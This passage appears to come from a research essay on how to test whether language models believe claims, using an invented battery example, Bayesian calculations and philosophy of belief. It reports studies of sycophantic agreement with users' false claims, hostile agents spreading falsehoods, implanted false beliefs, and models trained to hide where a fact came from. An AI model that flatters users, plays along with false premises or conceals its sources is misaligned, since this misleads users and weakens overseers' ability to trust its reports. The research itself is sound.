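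In an experiment closer to this situation, Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend a false claim was true. The conversations repeated the claim throughout, but the models no longer gave the false answers once the instruction was removed. If a model trained this way failed to infer a consequence of the claim, it would be because the model makes the claim only in its role, however good it is at combining facts.

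## Does the same limit apply to biased claims made in conversation?

The limit on combining facts is usually weaker when a claim appears in the current conversation than when the model learned it in training. If a model has just agreed with a user that the Calder battery uses sodium, the word "sodium" is already in its input, and the model only has to find it there and recall one fact about it. If the model still fails to state a consequence of the claim, that is better evidence of disbelief than the same failure would be for a claim learned in training. However, stating the consequence is weaker evidence of belief, because the model may only be following the text.

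### Three places a claim can be

In the example so far, the model learned the Calder claim from promotional texts, so the claim was in its weights. Now suppose a model that has never seen those texts tells a user that the battery uses lithium. The user replies that they have worked with batteries for 20 years and are sure it uses sodium. The model apologises and agrees. The claim is now in the conversation, but the weights have not changed. When the user starts a new conversation, the claim is gone, unless the service carries over notes from earlier ones.

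| Where the claim is | What the model must do to answer 11 | What the answer 3 could mean |
|---|---|---|
| In the current conversation | Find "sodium" in the text, then recall its atomic number | The model did not accept the claim, or it used the wrong element from the text |
| In the weights | Recall sodium internally, then recall its atomic number | The model does not believe the claim, cannot combine the facts, or retrieved the older fact |
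| Nowhere, because a new conversation has begun | Nothing would lead it to 11 | The model is using what it knew all along |

To find out which case applies, a researcher can open a new conversation and ask directly which element the battery uses. If the model answers "lithium", its earlier agreement depended on the conversation, and asking for the atomic number in the new one can't test whether the claim affected related answers. A researcher who always used new conversations, to avoid prompting the model, might find that none of a flattered user's claims affected the model's answers to related questions. The researcher would get the same result for any claim the model had accepted in conversation, including a correct one.

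Such claims can depend heavily on the text in the prompt, as an experiment with groups of AI agents illustrates. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), agents scheduled meetings through shared message boards, and hostile agents falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the same agent again whether the participant was travelling. With the full conversation in the prompt, 58% of the answers were false. This fell to 2% when the researchers removed the messages that their method had identified as supporting the claim. Removing the same number of messages at random left 41% of the answers false. Removing only the most important message left 50% false, largely because other messages repeated the claim.

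These agents had all accepted the claim once, but they repeated it 58% of the time when asked again. If they drew a consequence from it in 50% of trials, that would be close to the most a tester could expect. The tester therefore needs to repeat the direct question under the same conditions as the question about consequences.

Playing an assigned role can be harder for a model than agreeing with a user. Suppose the company's prompt tells the model to act as an enthusiastic salesperson but doesn't mention the battery's chemistry. The model then has to work out what the salesperson would say about the battery before it can recall anything about sodium. Until it writes "sodium" in the conversation, the bridge entity is missing from the text, and the limit on latent reasoning applies again.

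### Combining facts from the prompt

Once "sodium" is in the conversation, it helps the model just as a written step in a chain of thought would. Even Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions when Balesni and colleagues put the facts in its prompt, and stronger models do much better.

Greenblatt tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. For each step of a question, the prompt included a table of every possible answer, such as the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for each year. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. No model he tested could answer four-hop questions from memory.

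This task was easier than the Calder question in one respect, because the tables supplied every fact and the model only had to match words from one table to the next. In the battery conversation, the model has to recall sodium's atomic number itself.

Irrelevant facts in the prompt can make two-hop reasoning much harder for small models. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B short arguments about invented names. For example, an argument might state that a species belongs to a certain genus and that the genus belongs to a certain family. The model then had to complete a sentence naming the species' family. Adding one other species, with its own genus and family, halved the probability of the right answer, and the model then gave the two families about the same probability.

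To find out why, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on similar puzzles with five chains of facts each. At first it learned to tell final answers from bridge entities, but guessed among the five final answers. After about 800 training steps, it abruptly began using one layer to find the right bridge entity and the next to find the answer from it. Llama 2 seems to have been at the guessing stage. After a little fine-tuning on prompts with one distracting chain, Llama 2 could also handle prompts with four.

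This kind of guessing could affect tests of sycophancy, because a conversation in which a user persuades the model to abandon the answer "lithium" contains the names of both elements. A model that chose between them at random would answer 3 about half the time, even if it had fully accepted the correction. But the result comes from small models that were not trained as chat assistants. The larger models in *ImplicitHop* performed well despite irrelevant chains on questions with up to three hops.

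Llama 2 also had no older facts about the invented names to use instead. In the Calder conversation, the user's claim contradicts something the model had already learned. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with a benchmark called TRACK, which has 500 questions each on Wikidata facts, programming and mathematics. A typical question is where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born, when the model may still treat Rishi Sunak as the prime minister.

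The researchers split each question into single facts and asked the model about each one ten times. They counted a fact as known if the correct answer was the most common reply. They then put the facts the model lacked into the prompt, asked the full question, and let the model write out its reasoning. The model had to combine these new facts with others from memory, as in the Calder case. A response counted as a success only if the final answer was right and the reasoning contained every necessary fact. The table gives results for the Wikidata questions.

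| Model | No facts supplied | Missing facts for that question | Missing facts for all 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3% | 77.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | 14.2% |

Most of these models made good use of new facts in a short prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini did equally well when the prompt also contained hundreds of irrelevant facts. Llama 3.2 barely used the new facts, although it is larger than either Qwen model. This happened even though the facts were true and flattery played no part, so if Llama ignored the consequences of a user's claim about the Calder battery, that would be very weak evidence about sycophancy.

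TRACK cannot show whether Llama rejected the new facts or accepted them but failed to use them. It may also overstate how often the facts conflicted with older beliefs, because it counted a fact as missing even if the model had no settled answer of its own.

The gains were much smaller in programming and mathematics, and some models did worse with the extra facts than without them. OpenAI's o4-mini included all the necessary facts in its reasoning on 77% of the programming tasks, but also produced a working program on only 41%. Practical tasks are a common way to test whether a claim has spread, and these figures suggest that a model can fail them for reasons unrelated to the claim.

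Feng and colleagues also point out that a model can reach the right answer from an outdated fact, for instance if two politicians' spouses were born in the same place. The Calder question avoids this problem because sodium and lithium have different atomic numbers. Asking whether the battery's element is a metal would not avoid it, because both are metals.

### When a consequence appears because the model follows the text

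If the user in the Calder conversation asks for the atomic number, the model could reply "11" because it has come to believe that the battery uses sodium. It could also give the same answer because it is going along with a premise the user has insisted on, as a person might to avoid reopening the argument.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for a sign that could separate them. They put false facts in a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, and checked whether the model mentioned the prompt as its source. One of the facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They then asked for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital, the name of the highest national capital in North America, and a rough estimate of the elevation of Canada's capital. The model, Qwen3-8B, could reason in writing, and a second model checked both its reasoning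 and its answer.

The ordinary version of Qwen almost always named its source in these tasks, but it was less consistent in a separate test with 80 false facts. It acted on the false fact in 30% of responses in that test, including 8% where it didn't mention the source. About a quarter of the responses that acted on the fact therefore gave no sign that the model was only following its instructions. Naming the source is useful evidence that a model is treating a claim as somebody else's, but a single response that doesn't name it does not establish that the model believes the claim.

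The researchers then tried to make the model treat such facts as its own knowledge. They trained it on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in a special tag before the text. On simple questions about new facts placed in the tag, the share of responses that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after 10,000. On questions about a fact's consequences and on rough estimates, the trained model came close to one trained separately on documents about that fact. But it cited the prompt much more often than that model in practical tasks, and it gave up its claims more readily when challenged.

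Training can also remove the sign without changing the belief. In a later training stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on a fact without naming its source, and they warn that this may only have taught it to stop mentioning the prompt. Developers of commercial models may have discouraged phrases like "according to my instructions" for other reasons, such as making a sales assistant sound natural.

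A test that requires a bare number prevents the model from saying that its answer relies on the user's claim. If the model can reply only "11", the researcher cannot tell whether it would have added "assuming you're right that it uses sodium". Forbidding written reasoning makes it easier to measure whether the model can combine facts internally, but removes one of the few signs that the model is merely following the user's premise.

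### Claims made in a role

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran the closest experiment to a belief-propagation test for assigned roles. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five general types of people from past eras. For each role, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed. One statement for Charles Darwin was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

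The researchers inserted one of these statements into the conversation as if the model had just said it in character. They then asked a question whose answer depended on the statement, and another language model judged whether the answer's reasoning relied on it. In a separate test, they told the model that many experts disagreed, to see whether it would defend the statement.

They compared two ways of training a model for a role. The lighter one used 300 questions answered in character. The deeper one, called Open Character Training, also trained the model on a description of the character's worldview and on reflections written in the character's voice.

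| Model and training | Reasoned from the false claim | Defended it when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 300 answers in character | 34.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama, Open Character Training | 70.1% | 62.3% |
| Qwen, 300 answers in character | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen, Open Character Training | 53.8% | 41.6% |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that lighter role-play changes what a model says without much changing what it treats as true. Failure to combine facts is an unlikely alternative explanation, because the claim was already in the conversation. The two versions of Llama were trained differently but started from the same model and worked from the same false claims, so the difficulty of the questions cannot easily explain why one reasoned from those claims twice as often as the other. The deeper training may still have made the model more willing to stay in character without making it believe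 what the character says.

The challenge test included a control with true claims. The lightly trained Llama defended true statements from the character's era 64.9% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the false ones the character would have believed. The model backed down on about a third of the true statements too, so without the control a reader might take every retraction as a sign of disbelief.

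The results include no such figure for reasoning from a claim, so the 34.5% cannot be compared with a compositional baseline. The main figures also come from models given extra training, so they do not measure the rate for an ordinary model that a company has only told to play a salesperson.

### Agreement with users

Research on sycophancy has mostly examined whether a model changes its answer, and less often what else changes with it. Shapira and colleagues came closest to testing whether the agreement is sincere. They gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong answer. In one version, the prompt said that the user would see the model's reply. In the other, it said that only a private grader who cared only about factual accuracy would see it.

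The user's mistake moved the models' answers by about the same amount whether or not the user could see the reply. If the models had been agreeing only to please the user, they should have returned to the correct answer when the user could not see it. The researchers also checked that the models could tell who would see the reply and could use that information when it mattered.

This is evidence against the simplest account of sycophancy, in which the model keeps its original view and hides it from the user. But a model that simply follows the claims in its prompt would behave the same way, no matter who was going to read the answer. The experiment also repeated the original question and did not ask about consequences, which in the Calder case would be like asking again which element the battery uses without asking for its atomic number.

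*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) does include a question about consequences, though the false claims came from other agents, not a user. After a group of agents discussed something that does not exist, the researchers asked each honest agent to recommend three items of that general kind. The invented item appeared in 13.1% to 75.8% of answers, depending on the model and on how it answered. In one version, the agents could search for new information first.

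The range is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agents would recommend a real product they had discussed in the same way. An agent could leave out a real product because it preferred three others. It could also recommend the invented product because the name had come up recently in the conversation, without forming a view on whether the product exists.

Studies of motivated reasoning, in which someone reasons towards a conclusion they want to reach, also leave the question open. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models. Some prompts encouraged party loyalty, for example by saying that the respondent would have to justify their party preference, while others encouraged accuracy. The models then rated their support for a policy and, in two of the experiments, the strength of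 arguments for and against it.

No model's responses closely matched the human pattern across the experiments, so findings about people's motivated reasoning may not carry over to language models. The models' ratings of the arguments also did not always match their opinions of the policy. A person can reasonably support a policy and still find the arguments against it well made, so this mismatch need not mean that a biased opinion failed to affect the ratings. The experiments did not test whether a model that had adopted a factual claim would accept what follows from it.

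No published study seems to have asked a sycophantic model about the consequences of a user's false claim and compared the results with a compositional baseline. Such a study would need a second group of conversations in which the user corrects the model about something it has no reason to dispute, such as the element in the Marlow battery. Both groups would also need to use written reasoning in the same way, since reasoning can affect whether the model adopts the claim in the first place. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), for example, all three models moved from an uncertain answer to the user's mistaken one more often with reasoning switched on.

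## How much should a missing consequence lower confidence that a claim is believed?

A wrong answer about a consequence of a claim can be strong evidence that the model doesn't believe the claim, or almost no evidence, depending mainly on how often the model would draw that consequence if it believed the claim. If it would do so 95% of the time, one wrong answer can lower the probability of belief from 50% to about 5%. If it would do so only 20% of the time, the same answer lowers it to about 45%.

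These figures come from Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They depend on the assumption that a model can believe a claim without being able to use it, which some philosophers deny.

### The calculation

The calculation needs three numbers:

- p, the probability, before the test, that the model believes the claim;
- c, the chance that the model gives the expected consequence if it believes the claim;
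- g, the chance that it gives the expected consequence if it does not.

In the Calder case, the expected consequence is the answer 11, and the compositional baseline estimates c. A model that does not believe the claim might still answer 11 by guessing or taking a shortcut, so g is rarely zero.

A model can fail while believing the claim, which has probability p(1 − c), or fail without believing it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − g). The probability of belief after a failure is the share of all failures that come from believing models:

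P(belief after a failure) = p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The formula for a success has the same form:

P(belief after a success) = pc ÷ [pc + (1 − p)g]

The table uses p = 0.5 and g = 0.02. The last column assumes the ten questions are independent, so failing one doesn't make the model more likely to fail the next.

| c | After one failure | After one success | After ten independent failures |
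|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.98 | almost 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.97 | almost 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

When c is low, a success is far more informative than a failure. At c = 0.2 and g = 0.02, a success multiplies the odds of belief by c ÷ g, which is 10, while a failure multiplies them by (1 − c) ÷ (1 − g), or about 0.82. It takes about eleven failures to cancel one success. A researcher who reports only the success rate of a weak model can easily miss this, because one right answer in twelve looks like a poor result even though it leaves the odds roughly unchanged.

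The starting probability also matters. If a researcher were already 90% confident from other evidence that the model believed the claim, one failure would lower that confidence to 88% at c = 0.2 and to 31% at c = 0.95.

### Which wrong answer the model gives

The formula treats all wrong answers alike, which wastes information. A model that relies on lithium should answer 3, whereas one that accepts the claim but gets lost might also answer 19 or "sodium". Suppose, with invented figures that keep c at 0.2 and g at 0.02, that the answers are distributed like this:

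| Answer | If the model believes the claim | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20% | 2% |
| 3, the old answer | 50% | 90% |
| Anything else | 30% | 8% |

If the probability of belief starts at 0.5, the answer 3 lowers it to 0.36, but any other wrong answer raises it to 0.79. The researcher would need to measure the rates behind these figures. The rate of old answers is hard to measure with a neutral claim, such as the one about the Marlow battery, because it replaces no older fact.

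### When the consequence is itself uncertain

A perfect reasoner would answer 11 every time if it believed that the Calder battery uses sodium. Many other consequences are less definite. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some other country, so it is unclear what a model should then answer about Obama's nationality. Similarly, biologists could reasonably disagree about how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous.

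The right conclusion also depends on what else the model believes. Suppose a researcher asks whether an airline would accept the Calder battery as cargo. A model that believes the claim might give an unexpected answer because it has unusual beliefs about cargo rules. If 70% of believing models have the background beliefs that lead to the expected answer, and a model combines such facts 60% of the time, c is about 0.42. Using a 60% baseline from questions about atomic numbers would overestimate c. Hase and colleagues recommend checking a model's background beliefs before treating a surprising conclusion as a fault in its reasoning.

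They also built a test in which the right degree of change is known. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world, where some facts made others more likely without guaranteeing them. For example, someone who studied at a school of architecture was likely to be an architect. A statistical model fitted to the same sentences gave the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The language model's probabilities consistently differed from these.

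The experiment calculates what should follow instead of relying on the researcher's guess, but it does not identify the cause of the failure. Hase and colleagues suggest that when an edit fails to spread, the editing method could be at fault, the model may have limited ability to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may imitate the people who wrote its training text instead of holding consistent views of its own.

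### Why ten failures may be little better than one

At c = 0.2, ten independent failures lower the probability of belief from 0.5 to 0.12. But failures in a belief-propagation test are rarely independent, because one obstacle can make a model fail every question.

The same thing happens with people. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes a man called Jack whose neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he cannot remember. Asking him the second question in ten different wordings would probably produce ten failures, but because they would all have the same cause, they would be no better evidence than the first failure that Jack lacked the information.

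A language model may be unable to use a whole relation in this way, such as the one from an element to its atomic number. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model cannot combine the Calder claim with any atomic number, in which case it answers 11 2% of the time, the same rate as a model that does not believe the claim. If it can combine them, it succeeds 92% of the time. The average is still c = 0.2, so one failure lowers the probability of belief to 0.45, as before. Ten failures lower it only to 0.44. After the first few, the researcher can be nearly certain that the model, if it believes the claim, cannot combine it with atomic numbers, so further failures of the same kind add almost nothing.

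Failures are stronger evidence when the questions cover different relations. If the ten questions covered five relations, with two questions on each, and the model's ability to use each relation were independent of the others, ten failures would lower the probability to about 0.25. The five relations could be sodium's atomic number, symbol, melting point, discoverer and reaction with water.

Even these five could fail together, because all the relations start from sodium. In Shi's experiments, the network's internal representation at that point in the question often still resembled the older entity. If the model represents the element in the Calder battery as something close to lithium, every question that depends on that element is likely to fail, whatever the relation. An average success rate shows only how often failures occur, so the researcher also needs to know how they cluster.

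### When a model plays along

A model that goes along with a claim it does not believe can still state the consequences, which raises g. The table compares three situations, again with p = 0.5 and invented values of c and g.

| Situation | c | g | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned the claim in training and rarely combines facts | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
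| The claim is in the conversation, and the model does not play along | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| The claim is in the conversation, and the model usually plays along | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

In the last row, a success is almost no evidence of belief, because the model would probably have given the same answer without believing the claim. A failure is still evidence against belief, though weaker than in the row above. If g were equal to c, neither result would change the probability of belief.

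Tests by Slocum and colleagues suggest that g can be high when a claim comes from the prompt. Their prompted models used false claims about as readily as the models trained on documents. But when the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, the prompted models gave far fewer answers that fit the claims. They also often abandoned the claims in a four-turn debate with another model. The models trained on documents mostly kept theirs, except for some of the most obviously false ones.

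Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting did not change what the model believed. The test is not decisive, because the instruction to answer from first principles may have overridden the instruction to accept the claim. But a model that drops a claim as soon as its instructions change was probably following instructions when it stated the claim's consequences.

The value of g can also be high because the model was likely to give the expected answer even without the claim, as with some of the false recent events that Slocum and colleagues implanted. A researcher can estimate this part of g by asking the model the same questions before it encounters the claim. The part that comes from playing along is harder to measure, because measuring it requires cases where the model goes along with a claim it is known not to believe.

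### The objection that an unusable claim is not believed

The calculation treats believing a claim and being able to use it as separate. On several accounts of belief they are not, so a model's failure to combine the claim with other facts is part of not fully believing it.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, beliefs are usually thought to be unified by their role in producing action. Stich argues in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* that beliefs differ from other mental states that help produce them because beliefs are consciously accessible and inferentially integrated, meaning that they combine with one another to yield new conclusions.

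Knowledge of grammar is a common example of a state that lacks both features. Linguists often attribute knowledge of elaborate rules to ordinary speakers, who follow the rules without being able to state them. A linguist might unconsciously follow a rule, believe that if the rule holds then some theory is true, and still have no inclination to accept the theory. The rule guides the linguist's speech but does not combine with the linguist's beliefs. In the same way, "the Calder battery uses sodium" might guide what a model says about the battery without the model believing it.

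In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein draw on a similar idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that "beliefs" that do not cohere with any others would not be beliefs at all. Their own criteria are less strict. A representation can satisfy each one to a degree, and the better it satisfies them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. By that standard, a model that can say "sodium" but never reason from it would believe the claim to some extent, but less than a model that could do both.

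If this objection is right, a tester should not excuse a model's failure because it combines facts badly, but should also start from a lower probability. In the example where the model had a 20% chance of being able to combine the claim with atomic numbers, a 50% chance that it accepts the claim means only a 10% chance that it both accepts the claim and can use it this way. After one failure, that 10% falls to about 1%. The probability that the model accepts the claim, whether or not it can use it this way, falls from 50% to 45%.

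The low final figure on the strict definition is therefore due in large part to the model's general weakness, which the researcher could have known about before asking anything about the Calder battery. Under the same definition, it would also be unlikely that the model believed the harmless claim about the Marlow battery. Someone who applied the strict definition only to the biased claim would be treating a general limitation as a sign of bias.

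### People also miss consequences

The most familiar reply to the objection is that people fail to draw many consequences of what they believe. Schwarz's examples in *Logical omniscience* include miscounting change and complaining that it is wrong, and making a stupid move in chess. The chess player can see where the pieces are and knows the rules, which together determine how the opponent can reply. But we would not conclude from a blunder that the player did not believe that bishops move diagonally.

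A defender of the strict view could answer that chess is difficult, whereas the atomic number of sodium is an obvious next step. Perhaps believing a claim only requires drawing its obvious consequences. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, explain why this requirement is hard to contain. Suppose that A obviously implies B, B obviously implies C, and so on through a long proof to Z. If a rational person is never less confident of an obvious consequence than of the claim it follows from, then

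confidence in A ≤ confidence in B ≤ confidence in C ≤ … ≤ confidence in Z

so the person must be at least as confident of Z as of A, even if it took mathematicians years to find the proof. A rule that requires someone to respect every obvious step at once therefore also requires them to respect conclusions that are far from obvious.

This argument does not apply to a failure on one short step, and the comparison with people has limits. Hase and colleagues wrote in 2024 that language models' answers were much less coherent than people's. But they also wrote that a rational agent should not spend all its time working out the consequences of each new fact, because it has other things to do. A model that must immediately reply with only a number has even less opportunity to work out those consequences than a person who can stop and think.

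A related reply uses linguists' distinction between competence and performance, which separates what a speaker knows about a language from the mistakes the speaker makes when tired or distracted. On this view, a model might have everything it needs to reason from the Calder claim but fail because the test does not let it write out the steps. But a researcher could blame performance for any failure, and then no evidence could count against the hypothesis that the model believes the claim. The reply is convincing only if the researcher can find the same limitation with claims that nobody doubts the model accepts.

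*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* questions whether integration is a good criterion for belief. It discusses people whose behaviour conflicts with what they say, and argues that the states behind their words also meet the criterion only imperfectly, so both kinds of state are equally good candidates for belief. By this reasoning, the Calder model's habit of saying "sodium" and its habit of calculating with lithium could both count as beliefs.

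### Beliefs that only some questions reach

Another reply draws on the theory that a mind keeps its beliefs in separate fragments. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled that he used to think Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true. Lewis suggested that he had not noticed because different fragments of his beliefs came into use on different occasions and he never reasoned from all of them at once. When he put them together, he changed his mind about the directions.

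Robert Stalnaker proposed a similar view in 1984. As Elga and Rayo explain it, each of a person's actions may follow from a coherent picture of the world even if no single picture guides them all. Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table, which lists the information available under each condition. Jack's table would have the fact about apartment 23-H in the row for questions that start from a name, but not in the row for questions that start from an apartment. A table for the Calder model might look like this:

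| Condition | Information the model can use |
|---|---|
| A customer asks what the battery is made of | The battery uses sodium |
| A researcher asks for the element's atomic number and allows only a number | The battery uses lithium |
| A researcher asks the same question and lets the model write out its steps | The battery uses sodium |

On this account, we can't fully answer "Does the model believe the claim?" without specifying the condition. A belief-propagation test measures only one row of the table, so a failure there doesn't show what the other rows contain. The account also helps explain why failures cluster, since questions in the same row draw on the same information. Elga and Rayo add that the rows must not be too narrow. If every question had its own row, the table would list the model's answers without explaining them.

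Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that the theory of fragmented belief explains little. If a fragment is active whenever it guides someone's behaviour, then saying that Lewis acted on one belief because its fragment was active only repeats that he acted on it. A more useful explanation would identify the conditions that make a belief available, such as cues that prompt a memory, and researchers can study those without mentioning fragments.

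Norby's other criticism, which matters more for sycophancy, is that if believing a claim only requires acting on it in some circumstances, belief becomes hard to distinguish from accepting something for the sake of conversation. Suppose somebody says that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. A listener who knows the tooth is not gold may still talk about "the man with the gold tooth" to avoid a pointless correction, and so briefly act as if the tooth were gold without believing it. A model that plays along with a user's claim about sodium does much the same. The fragmentation reply can therefore count the Calder model as a believer only by making it easy for a flattering model to count as one too. Norby allows that further conditions, such as how the state arose, might distinguish belief from this kind of acceptance.

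*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also contrasts fragmentation with another way to explain how a mind can hold information without using it, based on how a thinker processes representations. Shi's results seem to fit that approach at least as well, because correcting a single internal representation fixed many of the failures and nothing in the experiment required two separate sets of beliefs.

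People sometimes have a motive for isolating a belief. Marcus, in *Precis of Belief, Inference, and the Self-Conscious Mind*, describes a father who finds money missing from his wallet and has every reason to infer that his son is stealing again. If the thought is too painful, he may keep it apart from his other beliefs and never make the inference. Training could have a comparable effect on a language model, even if the model feels nothing. For example, rewards for praising a product could confine a claim to sales conversations. There would be no reason for a neutral claim learned from ordinary text to be confined this way.

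### Comparing the biased claim with a neutral one

Despite the dispute over the word "belief", a test can therefore still answer one question, whether the model holds the biased claim differently from neutral claims. If the model draws the consequence far more often for the Marlow battery than for the Calder battery, someone who defines belief by use would say it believes the Marlow claim and hardly believes the Calder claim. Someone who allows for unusable beliefs would say the model can reason from claims like these, so its failure with the Calder claim needs another explanation. Both would agree that the model treats the two claims differently.

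If the model does equally badly on both batteries, it doesn't fully believe either claim under the strict definition, though it may believe both under the looser one. Under either definition, the result is no evidence that the pressure behind the Calder claim has affected how the model uses that claim.

Hase and colleagues question whether a language model has beliefs of its own at all. On one view they discuss, a model trained on the writing of many people represents the beliefs of whichever author it is imitating. The Calder model might then answer "sodium" when a question resembles a brochure and use lithium when it resembles a chemistry exercise, without believing either. Hase and colleagues think that later training for truthful and consistent answers may give a model beliefs of its own, but nobody knows how far it does. The comparison between the two batteries does not depend on whether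 the model has its own beliefs. If it used potassium for the Marlow battery in chemistry exercises but lithium for the Calder battery in the same exercises, the two claims would still have had different effects on it.

The comparison is uninformative when the model almost never draws the consequence from the neutral claim. If the rate for the Marlow battery is 3% and the model answers 11 by chance 2% of the time, even complete disbelief in the Calder claim could lower the model's success rate by only one percentage point. The researcher would then need an easier question before either definition of belief could be useful.

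## Can written-out reasoning or internal measurements settle the question?

If a model misses a consequence of a claim even when it can write out its steps, that is stronger evidence that it doesn't believe the claim, because written steps remove most of the difficulty of combining facts. But writing can also change what the model concludes, and the model may follow the text it has written whether or not it believes the claim. Measurements inside the network avoid some of these problems, but one meant to detect belief may only detect that a statement is familiar or sounds ordinary.

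### What written steps add to the Calder test

Suppose the model answers 3 when it can reply only with a number, and the researcher asks again but lets it reason in writing first. The model no longer has to do both hops internally, so if it still answers 3, difficulty with latent reasoning is a poor explanation.

The written steps can also help to explain the answer:

| What the model writes | What it suggests |
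|---|---|
| "It uses sodium, so the answer is 11." | The model can use the claim, and the bare answer probably failed because of the limit on latent reasoning |
| "It uses lithium, so the answer is 3." | The model does not believe the claim, or the question retrieved the older fact |
| "It is advertised as a sodium battery but contains lithium, so the answer is 3." | The model knows the claim and rejects it |
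| "It uses sodium, so the answer is 3." | The answer did not come from the written steps, or the model has the wrong number for sodium |

The second reply is still ambiguous because written steps help mainly with the second hop. The model has to recall the battery's element either way, and if the question leads it to recall lithium, writing that down only carries the old fact into the next step.

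The previous section's calculation can show how much written reasoning helps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model using written reasoning answers 11 in 90% of trials if it believes the claim and in 2% if it does not. One failure to answer 11 then lowers the probability of belief from 50% to about 9%. But if reasoning makes a believing model abandon the claim in 30% of trials, its success rate falls to 63%, and the same failure lowers the probability only to about 27%.

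### Does reasoning make a model drop the claim?

A model that writes at length about the Calder battery may recall the old data sheets, notice that they contradict the promotional texts, and decide that the promotional texts were wrong. Its final answer would then reflect a view it formed during the test.

Slocum and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing. They used synthetic documents to implant six false claims: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the training cutoff. They then tried four ways to make the model reason longer: asking for up to 30 steps, asking for deeper analysis, telling it to imagine it had anything from five seconds to a full working day, and forcing it to write an exact amount. In every version, they told it to think critically and look for contradictions.

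None of these methods consistently reduced the false answers. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. In one response about baking cakes, the model wrote that 350 °F was common advice but still chose 450 °F.

The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These changes were usually toward the truth when the false claim was egregious, and toward the false claim when it was more plausible. The Calder claim is fairly plausible, so reasoning might make the model more likely to endorse it.

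This is reassuring for a tester who wants to allow written steps, but the questions were about the claims themselves, not their consequences. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that developers may not yet have trained models to use reasoning to question what they believe. A later model trained to do this could drop implanted claims more often.

### Following the text already written

Once the model has written "the Calder battery uses sodium", it can reason from that sentence to 11, just as it could from a user's statement. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, a model that took a side early in its reasoning rarely switched later. A long chain of steps that all assume sodium may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence of belief than the first step alone.

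Other results suggest that models rely heavily on text in their context. When a simulated web search returned a false description of the world, a Llama model that had not been trained on the claim often gave answers that fitted the description. In another test, Slocum and colleagues asked models trained on a false claim to criticise an answer they had just given. In some cases, the models found the false claim more easily when told that another model had written the answer.

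Churina and colleagues asked models trained on false statements to justify the false answers. After up to 300 training steps, the models gave coherent but false explanations. For example, they justified an atomic number of 4 for helium by saying that helium has four protons, when it has two. Four protons follows from an atomic number of 4, but the request had supplied that number, so the explanation is weak evidence that the model believed the false answer.

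After more than 1,000 training steps, the models still gave the false answers, but their explanations and written reasoning had deteriorated into fragments and repeated phrases. A researcher who counted how often the models failed to state the consequences of those answers at that stage could mistake damage to their writing for disbelief.

### Models that always reason

Some models reason before every answer, which makes it hard to compare their answers with and without written steps, as Greenblatt found with Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3-8B's reasoning can be switched off, but Sutradhar and Roger left it on for all their belief measurements, so their results don't measure how well the model combined facts internally.

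The researcher can still test such a model with reasoning switched on, as long as the baseline uses reasoning too. But if the service hides the reasoning steps, the researcher cannot tell whether the model answered 3 because it rejected the claim or because it never recalled it.

### Reasoning and agreement with users

Written reasoning has mixed effects when the claim comes from a user. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from TRACK's, tested six older models on about 3,000 questions with a right answer and about 3,000 without one, such as whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a personal project.

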